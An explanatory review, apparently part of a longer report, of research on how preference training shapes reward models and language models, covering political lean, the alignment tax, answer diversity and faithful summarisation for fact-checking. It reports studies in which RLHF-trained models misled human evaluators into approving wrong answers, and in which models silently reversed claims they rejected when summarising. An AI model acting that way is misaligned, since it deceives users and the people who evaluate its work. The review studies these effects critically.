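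The raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test, so the 79% is weak evidence of real differences in viewpoint. The raters' written reasons are better evidence. On the use of Malay in private companies, for example, they accepted one answer for its practical advice and another for explaining the tension between national identity and business habits. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. An ordinary reward model would score all three answers, so the less popular ones would disappear only if developers kept just the top-scoring answers or optimised very hard for the scores.

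### A political lean in reward models

Preference data mix accuracy with helpfulness and harmlessness, so a political lean in a reward model could come from any of them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate accuracy by training reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They then measured how the models scored political opinions.

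The researchers used four training sets: TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia), and 4,000 simple true and false statements generated by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open pretrained models, on each set, for 12 combinations. To test them, they used 13,855 pairs of opinions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that clean-energy subsidies distort the market.

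In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, also leaned left. The largest leaned furthest, but the three also differed in their training.

The lean depended heavily on the topic. The table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones for each topic, which is the sum of the general and topic-specific terms in the researchers' regression.

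| Topic | Existing reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because reward models can use different scales. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.37 means the left-leaning statement would win about 80% of comparisons, and a gap of 0.23 means it would win about 56%. Even the smaller gap could matter after training, since optimisation at β = 10 would turn a 50/50 split between the two statements into 91/9.

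Fulay and colleagues tested whether either of two flaws in the training sets explained the lean. Using keywords and manual checks, they found political material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other sets, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share wording, such as more frequent use of "not", by training a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. Its lean resembled that of the larger models on the generated statements, so wording may explain the result there, but not on the other three sets. A model this simple would miss subtler similarities, such as tone.

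The remaining possibility is that on some topics the left-leaning statement has better evidence behind it. A reward model trained on truth should then score that statement higher, and the lean would be a sign of accuracy. The test cannot settle this because its statements have no truth labels, and many are value judgements that could not have them.

The lean could also come from pretraining, if Pythia had already learned to associate left-leaning statements with reliable text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the general idea but does not appear to repeat this experiment. The test statements may also be partly responsible. A small Google model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones an average probability of only 0.65 of being conservative. Either GPT-3.5 wrote less typical right-leaning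 statements or the Google model was worse at recognising them.

Training the same models with the true and false labels swapped would help separate these explanations. The lean should reverse if it depends on what the models learned about truth, and stay if any reward model built on Pythia would lean left on these statements. Fulay and colleagues left comparisons with other training objectives to future work, and there seems to be no direct replication. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a left lean in released chatbots, again varying by topic, but those studies cannot show which stage of training produced it.

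### From the reward to the trained model

A reward model's scores show which answers training will favour, but what the trained model does also depends on the starting model, how strongly it is optimised and which answers it generates during training. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

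*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long stories, and another wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether a story answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluator error before RLHF | Evaluator error after RLHF |
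|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, simple automatic tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three setups. People approved of more answers after RLHF, but their judgements of those answers were wrong more often.

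In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this to the experiment's setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't receive the story at all. As a result, the reward model couldn't recognise the right answers and the language model had little chance to learn them. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters also work without all the facts.

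Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer documents. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but truncated the stories again, accuracy barely exceeded chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the original evidence on approval and evaluator error.

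Both versions trained and tested the model on the same kind of question, so neither measures transfer. But the results suggest that how preference training affects accuracy depends on whether the rater or reward model has the evidence. A rater who compares two answers about a disputed claim without opening a source is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story.

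## Controlled training runs that test new tasks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to measure transfer. The team tested InstructGPT with raters, tasks and benchmarks that had little or no part in its training.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI started from GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the models' outputs.

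The preferences carried over well to new raters. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. Ouyang and colleagues also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a new rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would. But the new contractors came from the same vendors as the old ones, so these results are weak evidence that the preferences would carry over to raters with different politics or to professional fact-checkers.

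There is less evidence on new tasks. Only 3.5% of customers' prompts were for classification, and over 96% of the training data was in English. InstructGPT could still follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, but Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded, and they chose their example prompts by hand.

Two of their failure examples bear on fact-checking. InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it accepted the premise and listed theories that it attributed to experts. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the first mistake came from a shortage of training prompts with false premises, and that the second arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what is known, which led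 raters to reward hedging. A fact-checker with both habits would accept some false claims and hedge on claims that are easy to settle.

RLHF also lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as its users want. They reduced it by mixing pretraining text into RLHF, so the model kept training on next-token prediction while it learned from the reward. The table gives the largest models' automatic scores when the prompt included worked examples.

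| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does a passage support a conclusion? | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST: is a film review positive? | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or comparison | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| TruthfulQA: answers both true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

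The losses were mainly on questions about a supplied passage. The scores for SQuADv2 and DROP measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct but wordier answer loses points, and some of the loss may reflect style. Mixing in pretraining text restored the SQuADv2 score completely and the DROP score mostly. In tests on the smallest model, increasing the KL penalty instead did not eliminate the losses, even at 100 times its usual weight.

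RTE is the closest of these tests to fact-checking, because a fact-checker who has found a source must decide whether it supports the claim. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest SFT and RLHF models scored about the same. Without them, SFT scored 57.0 and RLHF 70.4. The theory predicts this pattern if preference training mainly draws out an ability the model already has. The 6-billion-parameter models also fit the pattern, as RLHF scored 19 points higher than SFT without examples and 7 points lower with them. Among the smallest models, RLHF scored no higher than SFT without examples.

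These differences are small for a test of 277 questions, where sampling error alone is about five points either way. The SFT and RLHF models are also not exactly matched. The SFT model in the table had trained on the example answers 16 times, while RLHF started from a version that had trained on them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. RTE questions also have settled answers, unlike contested claims.

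The rise on TruthfulQA is much larger, but only part of it comes from more answers being true. The SFT model's answers were true 52% of the time, and about half of those true answers were uninformative. After RLHF, 76% were true, and nearly all of those were informative. Preference training therefore made the model more truthful and more likely to give a definite answer, at least on common misconceptions.

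Ouyang and colleagues left open how their models behave on inputs where people disagree about the right response. They paid only one contractor for most comparisons, which saved money but hid any disagreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a later survey, notes that pretrained models often produce well-calibrated probabilities and that RLHF models may lose this calibration, with their probabilities skewed towards the likelier answers. The theory of amplification predicts the same thing. If so, a newsroom that used a model's confidence to decide which claims a person should check would miss more of the model's errors.

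### From Reddit posts to news articles

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of LLaMA 7B more systematically. The first had SFT only, and the second had SFT and then RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.05 (a β of 20). For the third, called best-of-16, the SFT model wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked one. This shows what the reward model contributes when the language model isn't trained on its scores.

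The researchers tested summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, they trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For instruction following, they used models that another team had already trained in the same way. They tested these on new instructions similar to those in the training data, on AlpacaEval, which collects instructions from several other datasets, and on prompts that each contained a sequence of steps. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer and chose the better one.

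The RLHF model won more of these comparisons than the SFT model on every test set, familiar or new. Best-of-16 won even more on summaries, while RLHF won the most on instructions. But a model can do better on new inputs because it was already better on familiar ones, without generalising any better, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's win rate fell between the two. On news articles and AlpacaEval, the SFT and RLHF win rates fell by similar amounts. On the multi-step prompts, which differed most from the training data, RLHF's fell much less. The researchers call the results mixed after controlling for performance on familiar inputs.

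The reward model was only slightly less accurate on news than on Reddit. It predicted which of two summaries people preferred 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% of the time for news articles, and people also agree less with one another about the news summaries. The generalisation bound that Li and colleagues offer as theoretical support for such results would not have guaranteed success on news articles after training on Reddit.

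Some of RLHF's advantage on news may reflect how GPT-4 judges summaries. Kirk and colleagues had two people judge answers to 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. On news, these people preferred the RLHF and SFT summaries to the reference equally often, 30% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. The human sample is too small to overturn the main result. On larger sets of recorded human choices, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another.

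A bigger problem for fact-checking is that a win meant only that GPT-4 rated one answer above another, so a summary could win even if it misrepresented the article. The tests show that an RLHF model still produces preferred answers on new inputs, but none of them required a classification with a right answer, let alone one with a contested label.

Kirk and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Goldberg (2023) that SFT teaches a model to make things up, because it trains the model to reproduce an example answer even when the model has learned nothing that supports it. RLHF uses answers the model generated itself, so under this hypothesis it puts less pressure on the model to make unsupported claims. If this is right, preference training should do less harm than SFT to verdicts on unfamiliar claims, but Kirk and colleagues did not test the idea.

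One experiment tested whether RLHF makes answers more alike by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording and overall meaning than those of the model without RLHF. RLHF made no meaningful difference on a third measure, contradictions between sentences from different summaries. This measure is the closest of the three to a model giving different verdicts on the same claim, but the result is weak evidence against amplification because the summaries being compared described the same post, which left either model little room to contradict itself.

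When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the variety of answers to each prompt fell further, although under the exact solution of the RLHF objective a heavier penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Real training can evidently depart from the formula, so the formula's percentages for disputed verdicts show at best the direction of a shift, not its size. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures the model's next-token probabilities or its finished answers.

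### Partisan text and misinformation

The closest controlled test on misinformation varied the pretraining text instead of the preference data. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) used RoBERTa, a small language model used mostly to classify text. The researchers made four partisan versions by continuing its pretraining on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They then fine-tuned each version on the same 20,690 items labelled by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and tested it on 5,911 others.

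| Extra pretraining text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% |

The versions differ by less than three points. For both news and Reddit, the left-leaning version did about two points better than the right-leaning one, so informal writing on Reddit cannot explain the whole pattern. The comparison cannot show why, because the versions were scored only against PolitiFact's verdicts. Left-leaning text might make a model better at spotting falsehoods, or it might make its judgements closer to PolitiFact's, if the organisation's choices also lean left.

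Feng and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they split the results by news source. The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more often missed it in left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. The version trained on left-leaning news averaged about 91% across five right-leaning outlets and 87% across five left-leaning ones, though it scored only 82% on the right-leaning *Washington Times*. Some of the gap may come from how hard each outlet's items were.

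For example, PolitiFact had rejected Donald Trump's claim about record levels of crime and Bernie Sanders's claim that residents of Flint, Michigan, paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. The original RoBERTa classified both claims correctly. Both right-leaning versions classified Trump's claim as true and Sanders's as false, while both left-leaning versions did the reverse.

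The results were similar for hate-speech detection, where the labels are more contested. Overall accuracy again barely changed, but the left-leaning versions were generally better at detecting hate aimed at groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting hate aimed at men or white people.

Preference training could plausibly have the same effect, since Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in reward models that varied by topic. But a lean in a reward model doesn't necessarily produce a lean in verdicts. Feng and colleagues also trained their models directly on fact-checks, and most chatbots' preference data would not contain as many. Partisan errors remained after training on more than 20,000 labelled examples, so a model with no such training might show larger ones. The experiment did not test whether preference training introduces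 these errors.

A test of whether preference training helps models judge news credibility would be more useful if it reported errors by outlet as well as overall. If the training made a model miss 50 more false stories from one side and catch 50 more from the other, its overall accuracy would stay the same.

Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan versions into an ensemble, which reached 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan version. They attribute the gain to the range of political perspectives, but combining several models often raises accuracy, so that range may not be the reason.

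### Small datasets with a slant

Fine-tuning on data that seems harmless can also give a model a political lean. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set contained 200 economics questions with answers written from a free-market point of view in dry academic prose. Another contained the same questions with answers from a left-wing point of view. Most of the sets contained nothing plainly false, and each kept to its own topic.

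The economics training shifted the model's answers on criminal justice, the environment, medicine and even holidays to the right or left, depending on the training data. Its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but by less. The researchers call this spread to other topics ideological generalisation. On their account, the model infers what sort of person would write such answers and then answers other questions as that person would.

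Some of the change may be that answers became less restrained in general. Graham and colleagues used two sets of prompts, one probing for hard-right views and the other for hard-left views, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for extreme content.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
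| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model's score on the hard-left prompts nearly tripled, which suggests that the training did more than move it to the right. Many of these prompts are worded to draw an extreme answer, though, so the scores partly measure how readily a model goes along with its user. On eight neutral questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model gave none.

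The results closest to fact-checking come from food safety and health. The researchers wrote accurate answers about food safety, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing the content. They also wrote marketing copy for supplements in which every claim had some research behind it. They trained one model on the rewritten answers and another on the supplement copy, then scored how firmly each model pushed back on prompts from users with dangerous delusions. The original model scored 0.74, the wellness-voice model 0.58 and the supplement model 0.59. A model trained on outright pseudoscience scored 0.10.

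The wellness-voice and supplement data contained no false claims, but the model still became worse at resisting false claims after training on them. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this, because scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, stayed within one point of the original.

These experiments used SFT on a narrow set of answers, applied to a model that had already been through OpenAI's own training. Ordinary preference data covers far more topics and has many authors, so any slants may partly cancel out. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual chatbot style, which most preference data shares, also weakened the shift. Mixing in generic data, however, did not remove the effect. Raters who consistently prefer one voice may still teach a model other things along with it, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with preference pairs.

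Such an experiment would need a neutral control, which may be hard to write. Graham and colleagues included a "balanced" set of economics answers, but it also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Either the answers had an unintended slant, or GPT-4.1 started to the left of what their writers considered balanced.

### Refusing a question and changing an answer

A model can also seem to have lost a bias because it now declines the questions that would reveal it. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave about 45,000 prompts on gender, caste, race, politics and other subjects to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot AI. Some prompts asked outright which of two people should get a job or an honour. Others tested for bias less obviously, for example with a sentence to complete. In one example, a model declines to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (a member of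 a historically oppressed caste) should lead a temple committee, but picks "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about a person considered pure and sacred.

Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI safety vendor, conclude that alignment suppresses bias in tasks that look like bias tests but leaves it intact in others. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. The table shows how often models refused and how often their remaining answers were stereotyped.

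| Models and task | Refused | Stereotyped when answered |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, choosing between people | 16.1% | 98.0% |
| All seven, completing a sentence | 9.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, choosing between people | 22.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, completing a sentence | 1.6% | 57.4% |

The models refused the open question more often, but when they answered it, they nearly always chose the stereotype. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, GPT-5.4-mini gave a stereotyped response to about 77% of the direct choices and 56% of the sentences. These two tasks are hard to compare because the researchers extracted the chosen option in one and used a language model to look for stereotypes in the other. Real reversals of stereotype occurred on a third task, which asked which of two scenarios was more plausible. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotyped scenario only 16% of the time on that task.

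The study cannot show that alignment caused any of these patterns. Kumar and colleagues treat xAI's Grok 4.1 as a less aligned model because it refused few prompts and gave stereotyped answers across all the tasks. But Grok differs from Claude and GPT in many ways besides preference training. Separating the causes would require matched checkpoints from before and after preference training. The earlier checkpoint might already answer the two kinds of task differently.

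If preference training works this way, it would complicate any test on news sources. Political bias had the highest stereotype score of the nine kinds of bias that Kumar and colleagues studied. Models refused 13.5% of political fill-in-the-blank prompts with a negative description but only 3.5% of those with a positive one. A model with the same pattern might decline to call a partisan site unreliable while readily calling another site trustworthy. A researcher who dropped the refusals before calculating accuracy would then score the two checkpoints on different sets of sites. Reporting refusals separately and asking about each site in more than one way would be safer.

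### No direct test so far

As with fact-checks and news ratings, no published study appears to score matched checkpoints on the labels that social scientists give to political text. This is hard to prove because developers often publish scores for several checkpoints of a model, and a relevant comparison could be in an appendix to a paper about something else, as the RTE scores are in the InstructGPT paper.

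Work on social-science labels has mostly tested whether finished models are useful to researchers. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) gave 13 language models 25 English-language tests from the field, which studies things like persuasion and political ideology, without first training the models on them. On labelling tasks, the models reached fair agreement with human annotators but did not beat the best models fine-tuned for those tasks. Ziems and colleagues conclude that language models can usefully join a team of human annotators. Their results don't show which stage of training made the models good or bad at the work.

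Until someone tests this question directly, the closest evidence comes from controlled training runs on related skills, such as summarising disputed claims or answering from a perspective given in the prompt.

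## Controlled training runs on claims the model rejects

A fact-checker has to know what an article says before judging whether it is true. If the article claims that a vaccine alters human DNA and the fact-checker records the opposite, the article will look accurate and its publisher more reliable than it is. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this mistake in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Because they compared checkpoints from before and after preference training, their experiment is closer than most to a matched test of fact-checking, though it only tests how models report a claim, not how they judge it.

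### The same document with two claims

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of a research announcement, with some help from the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each document presents a claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions, and the two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim. In one pair, for example, the first claim is that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and the second is that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers expected models to accept one claim in each pair and reject the other, that is, to call one true and the other false if asked.

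Each of 22 checkpoints summarised every document in one sentence. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, compared the summaries with the documents. It counted summaries as faithful if they reported the claim at full strength, even if a separate note warned that the claim might be wrong. Unfaithful responses included refusals and summaries that weakened the claim, called it false, treated the document as satire or reversed the claim without saying so.

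The main measure is the share of faithful summaries for accepted claims minus the share for rejected claims. After SFT, Tülu 3 70B scored 97.1% on accepted claims and 92.9% on rejected ones, a gap of 4.2 points. After DPO, it scored 96.7% and 65.5%, a gap of 31.2 points. The rate for accepted claims barely changed, so the model hadn't become worse at summarising in general. But it misreported about 260 more of the 940 documents with rejected claims than it had after SFT.

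The researchers had checkpoints from each stage for four models. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. RLVR narrowed it by three or four points in two of them and barely changed it in the other two. Zahraei and colleagues point out that the automatic checks used in RLVR don't reward faithful reporting, so there is little reason to expect them to restore it.

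Every finished model had a gap, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 32.3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Within each family, the larger model had the larger gap, possibly because larger models have learned more facts and so identify more of the false claims as false.

### Summaries that reverse the source

The gap was widest on the 386 pairs that the researchers classed as safety-related. These cover health misinformation, false science such as a flat Earth, and stereotypes about social groups. After SFT, Tülu 3 70B summarised 90.9% of the rejected claims in this group faithfully and reversed 6.2%. After DPO, it summarised 36.3% faithfully and reversed 46.9%. GPT-4o made a similar reversal when it summarised a document claiming that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. Its summary stated that the study had found no evidence of harm.

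Zahraei and colleagues argue that DPO removes the hedges and disclaimers that would have shown readers the model had changed something. The Tülu 3 70B results on safety claims don't fit this argument. Reversal was already the most common failure after SFT, and hedging rose slightly during DPO, from 2.3% to 4.9%. The main change was that the number of reversals increased more than sevenfold.

If a model refuses to summarise an article, a fact-checker can read it instead, but they would have no reason to suspect a summary that reversed the article's claim. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a model would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of the 22 checkpoints, but on safety claims it refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents and reversed only 1.3%.

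### Little effect on open disputes

As a control, the researchers included 306 pairs on politics, history and morality, and unsettled science such as the multiverse. The gap on these pairs was close to zero for every checkpoint, ranging from −3.9 to +2.6 points. The table shows that the effect of DPO on Tülu 3 70B depended sharply on the type of claim.

| Type of claim | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
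|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | 7.5 | 63.4 |
| Facts and mathematics | 5.7 | 21.0 |
| Politics, morality and frontier science | −1.0 | −1.3 |

DPO therefore made models report claims less faithfully when they treat those claims as false, but had almost no such effect on open disputes. One control document says that immigration reduces the wages of native-born workers, and its counterpart says that the effect is small. The researchers expected models to reject the first claim, but the models generally reported such claims about as faithfully as the opposite ones. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in reward models, but these results show no sign that such a lean leads models to misreport political documents.

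Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model misreports a source only when the source contradicts a belief the model holds confidently. This is plausible, but they sorted claims by category instead of measuring how confident each model was in each claim. Some of the control claims also aren't really open questions. One document describes the Armenian genocide as exaggerated for political purposes, a claim most chatbots would presumably reject. If models reported that claim as faithfully as the others, confidence can't be the whole explanation.

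The result still matters for fact-checking, because most claims that fact-checkers examine are false, as in FactCheckQA. A model that reverses a false claim may well give the right verdict when asked about it directly. The reversal becomes a problem when a system summarises articles and then judges the summaries. There is also a risk with true claims that a model wrongly rejects, such as news that contradicts its older training data. These documents don't test that risk, because the rejected claims in the factual and safety groups are false.

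### What in the training causes it

The researchers tested whether safety training was responsible by repeating the Tülu 3 recipe on Llama 3.1 8B, with and without safety data. For the runs without safety data, they used a language model to find training examples in which the assistant refused, gave a warning or moralised. They removed these examples and repeated some of the others to keep the amount of training the same. The table shows the gaps.

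| Training | Safety-related | Facts and mathematics | Disputes | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithful summaries on safety claims, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. After DPO without the safety data, the gap on safety claims was 7.5 points narrower but still 32.9 points, and the gap on facts and mathematics was 4.2 points wider. Across all claims, DPO widened the gap by 12.1 points with the safety data and 11.5 without it. Unless the filter missed many safety examples, most of the increase must come from something else in the preference data.

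This effect might come from rewarding accuracy. If raters mark down false statements, a model may learn to avoid writing them even when its task is to report what someone else has claimed. The researchers gave the Tülu 3 reward model pairs of answers written from templates, one faithful to the document and one not. It preferred the faithful answer in 97% of pairs about disputes, but in only 50% of pairs about health misinformation and 23% of pairs about plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. Mathematics doesn't fit this explanation, because the reward model usually preferred the faithful answer there even though it contained a wrong result. The findings also depend on how the researchers made the pairs. When they used real model outputs on safety claims instead of templates, the reward model had no significant preference.

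In another run, the researchers repeated the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B with 1,119 new preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a faithful summary of a claim the model rejects, and the other answer was unfaithful. The new model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO checkpoint on the same prompt. The algorithm was the same, so the preference data affect the gap.

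But both models started from an SFT checkpoint with a gap of only 6.3. That checkpoint summarised 88.4% of rejected claims faithfully, compared with 86.7% for the model trained on the new pairs. Training on the new pairs avoided most of the damage done by ordinary DPO, but it didn't make the model better than the checkpoint at reporting rejected claims. The researchers did not test how the new training affected the model's general ability or safety.

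None of these runs separates the effect of DPO from the effect of the training data, so RLHF on the same data might produce the same gap. Testing this would require training several models on identical preferences with different algorithms, which Zahraei and colleagues leave to future work.

### How far the result extends

The effect of DPO also depends on the task. The researchers used the same documents in three other tasks, each with an instruction to rely only on the document. The models had to answer a question about the document's conclusion, decide whether the document supported the claim, or copy out the conclusion. The table gives the gap before and after DPO.

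| Model | Answering a question | Deciding on support | Copying the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 26.3 → 23.2 | 28.2 → 31.4 | 1.2 → 12.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 13.0 → 35.1 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.6 → 6.9 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 6.7 → 3.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 3.8 → 14.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

Of these tasks, deciding whether a document supports a claim is the closest to a fact-checker's work. On that task, both Tülu 3 models already had a wide gap after SFT, and DPO added only about 3 points. The two Olmo 3 models had almost no gap before DPO, which added 4 points to one and 19 to the other. Someone who tested only the Tülu 3 models on this task would have attributed most of the gap to SFT or pretraining.

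Telling a model to report only what the document states can make its summaries of claims it rejects more faithful. For these claims, the instruction raised the rate of faithful summaries from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 65.5% to 77.2% for Tülu 3 70B after DPO. But it lowered the rate from 86.7% to 80.1% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out such disclaimers.

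Outright reversals may be rare on ordinary web pages. The researchers also gave seven finished models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, the models misreported 37–46% of the posts, mostly by weakening the claim. Across all tests on these posts, they reversed the claim in only 2 of 4,592 summaries. Some of the hedging may be good practice, since many editors would want a summary to say that a Reddit user "claims" something, but the scoring counts this as a failure if the post stated it as fact. The posts also had no matching versions with true claims, so the test can't show how much of the hedging came from rejecting the claim.

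The scores all depend on a language model's judgements of whether summaries are faithful. Its judgements matched those of the majority of five human annotators for all 100 summaries in a sample. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and the summaries all came from one model.

### Training aimed at accuracy

In factuality tuning, developers choose the preferred answer by checking facts instead of relying on raters to notice errors. In an early version, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write several answers to the same prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supported nine of the twelve claims in one biography (75%) and eight of the ten in another (80%), the second was preferred, even if the first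 was better written. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

Their other version needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a model, and scores the claim by the share of answers that match the most common one. This works when the model is more confident about true claims than false ones, but it would treat some disputed facts as errors. If a model gave 1957 as the year of Malaysia's independence half the time and 1963 the other half, a claim with either date would score only 0.5, though people can defend both. Training would then favour answers that left the date out.

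Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on prompts about people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. The table gives the share of claims that were correct.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| Tuned on model confidence | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Tuned on Wikipedia support | 89.5% | 78.3% |

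Factuality tuning clearly did better than Meta's RLHF here, although Meta's chat model had different training data and isn't a matched checkpoint. Human raters also found large gains when they compared an earlier Llama model's answers before and after it was tuned to make claims that Wikipedia supports.

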